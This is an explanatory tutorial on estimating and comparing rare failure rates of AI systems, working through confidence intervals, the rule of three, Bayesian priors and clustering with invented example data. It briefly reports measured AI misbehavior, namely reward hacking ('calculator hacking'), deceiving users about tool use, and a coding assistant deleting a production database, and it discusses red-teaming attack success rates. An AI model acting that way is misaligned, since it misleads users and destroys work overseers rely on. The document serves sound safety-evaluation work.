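# Estimating and comparing rare failure rates in AI systems

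## What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the probability that one unit of use of a system, taken from a stated distribution of uses, produces a defined failure. For AI systems, the rates that matter are often tiny. If a chatbot gives one bad answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 answers will contain no bad answers about nine times out of ten, yet a service that gives a million answers a day will produce around a hundred bad ones daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models (systems that generate text in reply to a written prompt) receive billions a day.

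### Event, exposure, reference distribution, grader

Anyone who reports a failure rate has made four choices, whether or not they state them. The event is what counts as a failure. The exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, measured in units such as outputs, conversations or miles. The reference distribution is the distribution of inputs that the rate refers to. The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure.

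*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about all four. To predict how often an unreleased model would misbehave after launch, the OpenAI team took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the model write the next reply. The events were 20 categories of misbehavior, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The unit of exposure was one assistant turn. The reference distribution was traffic from users who let OpenAI use their data, excluding temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, conversations with file attachments and a few other kinds of traffic. The grader was another model, GPT-5 Thinking, with a fixed prompt for each category. With these choices, the team measured "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking (gaming the training signal instead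 of doing the task), at 35.2 per 100,000 turns in the real use of GPT-5.4. Changing any of the four choices could have given a different number for the same model.

Many events are defined by a threshold on a graded scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score harm on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and counts an output as harmful at 0.75 or above. A lower threshold would have given an equal or higher rate. A precisely defined event may still not be a sensible one to count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who defines undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Its real example is a set of ten "harmful" prompts that a published study had classified as prohibited political activities.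 The paper found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

The unit of exposure varies by field. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. AI agents carry out multi-step jobs, so a whole task is often a more natural unit than a single output. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex.

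The reference distribution is the choice that readers most easily forget. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats a failure probability as a property of the model together with the prompt distribution, and its estimates for the same model changed substantially when the prompts changed. Developers often test on hard cases on purpose, and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 system card that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Such a rate can still track progress from one model to the next, but multiplying it by the number of daily users does not give a sound estimate of failures in production. The grader also affects the measured rate, because a test counts the grader's labels, and when true failures are rare even a few wrong labels can outnumber them.

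### Three invented systems

The data below are invented. They are there so that different methods can work on the same numbers.

Systems A, B and C each answer the same 500 prompts 40 times, which gives 20,000 outputs per system. The prompts are a random sample from the reference distribution, and the unit of exposure is one output. We assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes.

| Prompt | A: failures in 40 | B: failures in 40 | C: failures in 40 |
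|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other 493 prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total in 20,000** | **12** | **4** | **0** |

The observed rates are 12/20,000 = 0.0006 for A, 4/20,000 = 0.0002 for B, and zero for C. Expressed per 100,000, as Williams and colleagues do, A's rate is 60 and B's is 20. Their figure for calculator hacking lies between the two.

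### From a count to a rate

The simplest model of a single output is a Bernoulli trial: the output is a failure with probability *p* and benign with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* outputs are independent and share the same *p*, the number of failures *X* follows the binomial distribution,

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* outputs fail. The expected count is *np*. When *p* is small and *n* large, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answers with less arithmetic:

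P(*X* = *k*) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!, with λ = *np*.

The Poisson model also works when exposure is measured in hours or miles instead of separate trials. In that case, λ is the failure rate per hour or mile multiplied by the number of hours or miles observed.

Suppose A's true failure rate were exactly 0.0006. Then λ would be 12, and if the 20,000 outputs were independent, a repeat of the test would give exactly 12 failures only about 11% of the time. About 69% of repeats would give from 9 to 15 failures.

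The standard error measures this scatter as the standard deviation of the estimate over many repeats of the test. For an observed rate p̂ based on *n* independent yes-or-no results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*) and an approximate 95% confidence interval as p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For A, the standard error is about 0.00017 and the interval runs from 0.00026 to 0.00094. B's interval runs from nearly zero (0.000004) to about 0.0004.

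The formula breaks down for C. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is a single point, as if 20,000 benign outputs had proved that C never fails. Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations approximately follow a bell curve, but the bell curve fits poorly when there are only a handful of failures. A's interval is also weak because it treats the 20,000 outputs as independent, even though eight of A's twelve failures came from two prompts.

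### An average over prompts

Language models usually pick each next word at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can give a benign output on one run and a failure on the next. The per-prompt failure probability *p*(*x*) is the probability that one sampled output to the fixed prompt *x* is a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. The overall failure rate is its average over the reference distribution *D*:

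failure rate = E over *x* ~ *D* of *p*(*x*).

For example, System A's estimated per-prompt probabilities are 5/40 = 0.125 on prompt 1, 3/40 = 0.075 on prompt 2, 1/40 = 0.025 on each of four others, and zero on the remaining 494. They add up to 0.3, so their mean over the 500 prompts is 0.3/500 = 0.0006.

The zeros in that sum are only estimates. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. Most of the requests that looked safe had a small positive failure probability, which a single answer to each was unlikely to reveal.

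Because the rate is an average over prompts, chance enters an estimate twice: in which prompts the evaluator happens to draw, and in which outputs the model happens to sample. Miller splits the variance accordingly. For *m* independently drawn prompts with *K* outputs each, his result becomes

Var(estimated rate) = Var(*p*(*x*))/*m* + E[*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))]/(*mK*).

Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the part that contains *K*. Two extreme cases, both with a true rate of 0.0006, illustrate this. If every prompt had a failure probability of 0.0006, 20,000 outputs would be equivalent to 20,000 independent trials. If instead 6 prompts in 10,000 always failed and the rest never did, running each prompt 40 times would give no more information than running it once, and a random sample of 500 prompts would include none of the failing prompts about 74% of the time. Real systems fall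 somewhere between these cases, and an evaluator cannot determine where from the total count alone.

An evaluator can remove the randomness in a model's outputs. Eshra and colleagues did this by always taking the model's most likely next word, so their probabilities depend only on the prompts. This is a legitimate choice of what to measure, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise, because it can change the result. In one of his examples, removing the randomness alone raises a model's average score on true-or-false questions from 2/3 to 3/4.

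An evaluator may want the rate on these 500 prompts only, for instance because they are a fixed regression test. Then the draw of prompts adds no uncertainty and the interval can be narrower. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the rate on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the rate over the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. Tests with the same average score can also differ in how much results vary between repeats of a question and how much they vary between questions. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their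 results varied more from one question to another.

For a claim about future use, the population is the relevant target, and the 500 prompts are a sample from it.

### From outputs to conversations

A rate of 0.0006 per output sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how many outputs a person receives. If a conversation has 50 outputs and they fail independently, the probability of at least one failure is

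1 − (1 − 0.0006)^50 ≈ 0.0296,

or about 3% of conversations.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that outputs fail independently. Failures in one conversation often occur together, since a user who brings up a risky subject tends to stay on it. Suppose that only one conversation in a hundred is risky, that each output in it fails with probability 0.06, and that no other conversation ever fails. The rate per output is still 0.0006, but only about 0.95% of conversations contain a failure, with about three failures in each. In the extreme case, where a conversation fails on every output or on none, the rate per conversation is 0.06%. Dependence can barely raise the per-conversation rate, because that rate cannot exceed 50 × 0.0006 = 3%. The per-output rate alone therefore places the per-conversation rate somewhere between 0.06% and 3%, a fifty-fold range, and narrowing it requires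 counting the conversations that contain a failure.

Published figures for rare events in real traffic show the same gap between units. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, but 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These figures describe users' states rather than model failures, but the arithmetic is the same. If messages were independent, the two figures would agree only if people sent about seven messages a week. If people send more, the flagged messages must be concentrated among the same users. OpenAI's two figures for suicide are harder to compare because they count different events. The user figure counts people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure counts messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal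 thoughts.

The number of small units in a large one, such as claims in a response, can also differ between systems. The newsletter writer karozieminski, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-5.5's factual claims were about 23% more likely to be right than its predecessor's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because the newer model makes more claims in each response.

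A related mistake is to confuse the expected number of failures with the probability of at least one. The two are nearly equal only when the expected number is well below one. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and give the probability of at least one harmful output as roughly 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

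### Worst cases, attacks and severity

An average failure rate can be low even when a particular prompt is dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish several quantities, all calculated from each prompt's failure probability, *p*ᵢ. The worst-query risk is the largest failure probability among *n* prompts. The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single output, 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). The invented systems look rather different depending on which quantity an evaluator reports.

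| Estimate from the invented data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per output | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 40 outputs | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Highest failure share on any one prompt | 12.5% | 5% | 0 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each of the 500 prompts gets one output | 27% | 10% | 0 |

A fails three times as often as B per output, but on only twice as many prompts. The 12.5% is the highest of 500 noisy estimates, so it is probably high partly by luck, but the wider population may well contain prompts worse than any in the sample.

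Attack success rates are even further from a failure rate. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to provoke failures with inputs chosen or optimized for that purpose, and they usually report the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. Eshra and colleagues write that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but doesn't give the probability of those failures under an independent distribution of prompts.

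A reported failure rate also depends on how many attempts are allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for one attack method and 0.31 for a rival. The first figure came from searching 392 outputs per goal for the most harmful one, and the second from a single output. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will fail at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. On the invented data, a user who sent prompt 1 to System A 40 times would get at least one failure with probability above 99%, if the prompt's true failure probability is 12.5%. The rate over repeated attempts depends on the spread of per-prompt probabilities as well as their average. In the team's own runs on two Llama 2 models, making sampling more random left the single-output success rate near 0.2, except at the very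 highest settings, but raised the rate of at least one success in 49 tries. This happened because many prompts had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 tries.

None of these quantities measures how bad a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues account for severity separately, using the classical definition of risk as the probability of a violation times the expected severity given a violation. They weight a low-severity violation 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If all twelve of A's failures were low and all four of B's were high, A's risk per output would be 0.0006 × 0.25 = 0.00015 and B's would be 0.0002, so B would be the riskier system although it fails a third as often. This ranking depends on the weights. Four low-severity violations count the same as one high-severity violation, which seems hard to defend if the high one is the deletion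 of a production database, as happened in a real case Rabanser and colleagues cite involving an AI coding assistant. They leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still average out well.

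## What zero or a few observed failures show

A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate. System C produced 20,000 benign outputs and no failures, and the textbook interval for that result was a single point at zero. To find a useful upper bound, an evaluator can ask how high C's failure rate could be before 20,000 outputs without a failure would be surprising.

### The rule of three

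If every output fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* outputs are benign with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The ceiling is the rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system produces *n* outputs with no failures, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. C had no failures in 20,000 outputs, so its bound is 3/20,000 = 0.00015. At the 95% level, this result cannot rule out a failure rate that would produce about 150,000 failures in a billion outputs.

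The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99%, the numerator is 4.6, which raises C's bound to 0.00023. Failures also raise the numerator. At 95%, it is 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One failure among C's outputs would have raised its bound to 0.00024.

The same equation gives the test size needed to support a claim. Claiming fewer than one failure in 10,000 outputs at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 benign outputs. C's 20,000 outputs support that claim at only 86% confidence. Safety engineers have long used this calculation for software that must respond when called upon, such as a reactor's shutdown system. They call the failure rate per demand the "probability of failure on demand". *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that 4,602 demands without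 failure support a claim that this probability is below 0.001, with 99% confidence. The result assumes that the tests represent operational use and that the "oracle", the paper's word for the grader, is perfect.

### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval has zero width for System C, and it also fails when the count is small but not zero. Its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a failure rate, whenever the observed rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + *n*/*z*²), where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 20,000 outputs, this happens for counts of one to three. System B had four failures, so its lower limit is just above zero.

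Three other intervals cope with small counts. Clopper and Pearson published theirs, often called the exact interval, in 1934. It keeps every failure rate under which the observed count *k* would not be unusually high or unusually low. Its limits *p*_L and *p*_U solve

P(*X* ≥ *k* | *p*_L) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≤ *k* | *p*_U) = 0.025,

where *X* follows the binomial distribution, and *p*_L is zero when *k* is zero. For A, with 12 failures, the interval runs from about 0.00031 to 0.00105. For C, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n* = 0.00018. This is higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for an error in each direction.

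Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate *p* instead of from the observed rate p̂. It contains every *p* for which |p̂ − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Solving for *p* gives the limits

[p̂ + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A's limits are 0.00034 and 0.00105. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 0.00019 for C.

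The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analyst describes the unknown failure rate by a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), then after *k* failures in *n* outputs the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Jeffreys's prior is Beta(½, ½), so the 95% interval runs between the 2.5% and 97.5% points of

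Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½).

By convention the lower limit is zero when there are no failures. The interval is 0.00033 to 0.00102 for A and zero to 0.00013 for C.

| 95% interval, failures per 100,000 outputs | A (12 failures) | B (4 failures) | C (0 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 26 to 94 | 0.4 to 40 | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 31 to 105 | 5 to 51 | 0 to 18 |
| Wilson | 34 to 105 | 8 to 51 | 0 to 19 |
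| Jeffreys | 33 to 102 | 7 to 48 | 0 to 13 |

For A, all four methods roughly agree, and the main problem with the textbook interval is that it is too low. For C, the choice of method matters much more. Even the exact interval for B covers a nine-fold range, because four failures provide little information about the rate, no matter how many benign outputs there are. All of these intervals treat the outputs as independent, so they understate the uncertainty for A.

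### How the prior moves the bound

With no failures, a Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. With this prior, the 95% upper bound *p* after *n* benign outputs solves (1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1) = 0.05. That is the rule of three with one extra benign output, so C's bound is again 0.00015. Under Jeffreys's prior, the same data give a bound of 0.000096, about a third lower.

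When failures are rare, neither the uniform prior nor Jeffreys's prior is as neutral as its reputation suggests. The uniform prior assigns only a 0.1% probability to a failure rate below one in a thousand, and Jeffreys's prior assigns 2%. Few people would consider such a rate that unlikely for a commercial chatbot. Once there are a dozen failures, the choice of prior hardly matters. A's interval is 35 to 105 per 100,000 under the uniform prior and 33 to 102 under Jeffreys's.

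The smaller bound for C also comes with a weaker guarantee. A system whose true failure rate is just above 0.000096 would pass a test of 20,000 outputs without a failure about 15% of the time, and each time the Jeffreys bound would be too low. The exact method guarantees a correct bound in 95% of tests at every possible failure rate, whereas a Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief that follows from the prior and doesn't carry that guarantee. For a safety claim, the exact one-sided bound seems the better default, and with zero failures it is practically the same as the uniform-prior bound.

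### The case against the bell curve in small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluators of language models should stop using the textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on small benchmarks. Many newer benchmarks are small because expert questions are expensive. Examples in the paper include a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions.

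They tested the intervals on simulated data with known success rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much their average varies, also fell short. It cannot help with C, whose 20,000 outputs were all benign, because every resample is also all benign. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both came close to their target. The authors recommend these two and consider the exact interval too wide in practice.

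Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works well enough on large samples, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse there, and that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough. Their case is even stronger for rare failures, because the textbook approximation depends on the expected number of failures, *np*, which can be small even when *n* is large. C's test has 20,000 outputs, far more than the "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's title, and the textbook interval is still useless.

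Their preference for Wilson's interval is harder to apply to rare failures. Only about one true rate in a thousand would fall below 0.001 in the main simulations, so the results provide little evidence about rates that low, where Wilson's lower limit can be too high. After a single failure in 20,000 outputs, the lower limit is about 8.8 per million. If the true rate is just below that, a test of that size will contain at least one failure about 16% of the time, and the interval will then lie entirely above the true rate. This error overstates the danger, so it matters less for a safety claim than for a claim that a system has got worse. Wilson's upper limit for C is slightly higher than the exact one.

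### Empty cells

Researchers often split a test into many small cells, one for each combination of model, setting and condition. If failures are rare, most cells will contain none. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) gives an example. Three small language models repeatedly made the same tool call, and the software made calls fail at random with a known probability. Mao predicted that as failures became rarer, the models' explanations of them would get longer at first, then collapse once failures were rare enough to be mistaken for noise.

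At each of the three lowest failure rates, 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.0001, there were 30 cells of 50 calls. The chance that a cell contains no failure at a rate of 0.001 is

(1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.951,

and it is higher still at the two lower rates. All 90 cells turned out to be empty. In the pooled results, this looked just like the predicted collapse, although the models had simply had no failures to explain. Mao calls this the empty-tail artifact and advises researchers to check the number of events in each cell before they interpret a curve. When Mao then forced one failure into each of the empty cells, the collapse disappeared. In the condition where the models had to explain each failure at once, the explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words.

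The 90 empty cells are weaker confirmation of the formula than they appear. If the cells had been independent, all 90 would have been empty only about 9% of the time. But all cells at a given rate shared a random seed. If that gave them the same schedule of failures, there were only three independent draws, and the chance that all three would be empty was about 92%.

After 50 calls without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, which is 58 times the highest true rate among these cells. An evaluator who wants to see at least one failure can use the rule of three to plan the number of trials. At a failure rate of 0.0001, 10,000 trials have only a 63% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000.

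### The limits of failure-free testing

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades ago, at far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

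The NASA researchers also examine two ways around this. One is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

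The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

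*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. At the time, American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. If one death occurred, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total.

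A language model is easier to test than an aircraft or a car, because evaluators can run many copies in parallel and much faster than users would. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases, calculating that a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to check. Even with fast testing, a claim of one failure per billion outputs still requires three billion benign outputs, and a person or a program has to grade them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make a similar point about simulated testing. Once extensive testing is feasible, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

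The same two authors had earlier worked out what a clean record implies for the future. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, and that the observer starts from a particular form of ignorance. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is then

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

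A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. The formula corresponds to a uniform prior on the failure rate, and it applies almost unchanged to outputs. C has about a 50% chance of producing another 20,000 outputs without a failure, and a 2% chance of producing another million. A Jeffreys-type prior raises these figures to 71% and 14%. Even with that prior, a service that gives a million answers a day would probably fail at least once on the first day.

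Repairing a system makes it harder to bound its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to become confident in the fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. If developers retrained System A to stop its failures on prompts 1 and 2, they could not simply count the old version's benign outputs towards a bound on the new version's failure rate.

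### What prior evidence can add

Testing is rarely the only evidence. Developers also know how they built a system, how its predecessors behaved and what safeguards surround it, and a Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior. But if the test is small relative to the claim, most of the evidence has to come from the prior. Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that C fails less than once in a million outputs. Testing alone would take about three million benign outputs. C's test supplied 20,000, so the prior would have to supply the equivalent of the other 2.98 million, which is over 99% of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can claim a median time to failure of a million hours only by more or less believing it from the start.

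A predecessor's test record is the most concrete kind of prior evidence. If an earlier version of C had also produced 20,000 benign outputs, and both versions had the same failure rate, the combined bound would be 3/40,000 = 0.000075. If the evaluator gave the old outputs half weight, the bound would be 0.0001. The right weight depends on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software. A developer's general track record is even weaker evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so after ten successes the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

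Bishop and colleagues recount that the software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the 1990s, was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 0.0001 per demand. Industry experts could not agree that the design evidence justified this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 0.001 would be enough, and the regulators accepted it. Extensive testing directly supported the 0.001 figure only after the reactor was licensed.

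An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to defend one point on it. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use that partial judgment without assuming anything more. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The analyst then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the worst result among them.

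Bishop and colleagues worked this out for an assessor who is confident to degree 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*. Before any testing, the worst case puts a probability of 1 − *x* on a rate of exactly *y* and the remaining *x* on certain failure. The chance that the next demand fails is then *x* + *y* − *xy*. This is harsh: an assessor who wants a figure of 0.001 must be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 0.0001. After *n* demands without failure, certain failure is out of the question, and the remaining doubt moves to a rate *z*, which the analyst chooses to make the following probability of failure as high as possible:

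[(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*)^*n* + *xz*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n*].

In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. The worst-case expected failure rate is 0.010495 before testing and falls to 0.000573 after only 50 demands without a failure.

For C, suppose an assessor was 90% confident before the test that the failure rate was below 0.0001. After the 20,000 benign outputs, the worst-case probability that the next output fails drops from about 0.1 to 0.000102. Further benign outputs could not bring it below 0.0001, because the worst-case prior places no weight on lower rates.

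The result looks less impressive if the assessor asks for confidence in a bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the conservative answer as the lowest posterior confidence that any permitted prior gives. For a bound of 0.0001 on C, that confidence is still 90% after the test, because the worst prior puts the assessor's 10% doubt on rates just above 0.0001, which no realistic test can distinguish from 0.0001. For a looser bound of 0.00015, the same data raise the worst-case confidence to 96%.

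An assessor can reduce this conservatism by specifying more of the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer then approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work that starts from evidence that a system is "no worse" in a new setting than in an old one. This assumption is weaker than assuming equal failure rates, and is often easier to defend for an updated model.

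The addition with the largest effect is a belief that the system might be perfect. Suppose the assessor of C is still 90% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0001, but that 90% now includes a 10% probability that the rate is exactly zero. Under Bishop and colleagues' formulas, the worst-case probability of failure on the next output then falls from 0.000102 to about 0.000055. The probability of perfection rises from 10% to 45%, and would approach 100% with enough failure-free outputs.

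Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good engineering practice is evidence of this kind, because it aims to eliminate faults and gives little information about how often the remaining ones cause failures. Some belief in perfection is reasonable for a short program with a formal proof, but it is much harder to justify for a language model. Angell and colleagues found that many seemingly safe requests produced a harmful answer when sampled repeatedly. An assessor who assumes that C might never fail needs a specific reason, such as a filter that makes the defined failure impossible.

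## Failures that cluster on a few prompts

System A's failures are too concentrated to be independent. Five of its 40 outputs for prompt 1 failed. If every output had failed independently with probability 0.0006, the chance of five or more failures on at least one prompt would have been about one in 40 million. The intervals in the previous section are therefore too narrow for A.

### Why 40 outputs to one prompt are not 40 tests

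Once a prompt has produced one failure, another output to the same prompt is far more likely to fail than an output to a random prompt. In A's data, the chance is about 5.6%, over 90 times the overall rate of 0.06%. All 40 outputs to a prompt are drawn independently with the same failure probability, which the evaluator doesn't know. The first failure is evidence that this probability is high, but it doesn't cause later failures.

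The failure counts show how strong this effect is. Let *y*ᵢ be the number of failures on prompt *i*. For A, the mean count ȳ is 12/500 = 0.024, and the variance between prompts is

*s*² = Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)²/(500 − 1) = 37.7/499 ≈ 0.076.

If outputs failed independently with the same probability, the variance of the failure count would be 40 × 0.0006 × 0.9994, or about 0.024, nearly the same as the mean. The actual variance is 3.15 times as large. Variance in failure counts above that of the binomial or Poisson model is called overdispersion.

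The ratio of 3.15 is also A's design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimated rate. When every prompt has *K* outputs, the design effect is

*D* = 1 + (*K* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the within-prompt correlation. It is 0 if two outputs to one prompt are no more alike than outputs to different prompts, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. A's correlation is (3.15 − 1)/39 ≈ 0.055, which looks small, but 39 other outputs share each output's prompt. Dividing 20,000 by 3.15 gives an effective sample size of about 6,350. A's test is about as informative as 6,350 outputs to 6,350 different prompts.

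The standard error grows by a factor of √3.15 ≈ 1.77, from about 0.00017 to 0.00031. The normal 95% interval is then 0.0006 ± 0.0006, or from just below zero to 0.0012. A lower limit of zero makes no sense for a system that has failed twelve times, so we need a better kind of interval to use with the larger standard error.

Running each prompt more often helps surprisingly little. With 400 outputs per prompt instead of 40, A's test would have 200,000 outputs but an effective sample size of only about 8,700. The ceiling for 500 prompts is 500/ρ, or about 9,100. Survey statisticians have a rule for splitting a budget in this situation. If a new prompt costs *c* times as much as one more output, the most efficient number of outputs per prompt is

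*K* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With A's correlation and *c* = 1, the best number of outputs per prompt is about four. Forty would be best only if a new prompt cost about 90 times as much as another output, as it might if experts had to write each prompt.

### Correcting the standard error

The quickest correction is quasi-Poisson scaling. The analyst keeps the Poisson estimate of the rate but assumes that the variance of each count is φ times its mean, and estimates φ from the data:

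φ̂ = [1/(*m* − 1)] Σ(*y*ᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²/μ̂ᵢ,

where *m* is the number of prompts and μ̂ᵢ the expected count on prompt *i*. All standard errors are then multiplied by √φ̂. A's φ̂ is 3.15, so its standard error is again 0.00031. Most software does this on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error of A's log rate is √(3.15/12) ≈ 0.51. Converting back gives an interval of 0.00022 to 0.0016, which cannot go below zero.

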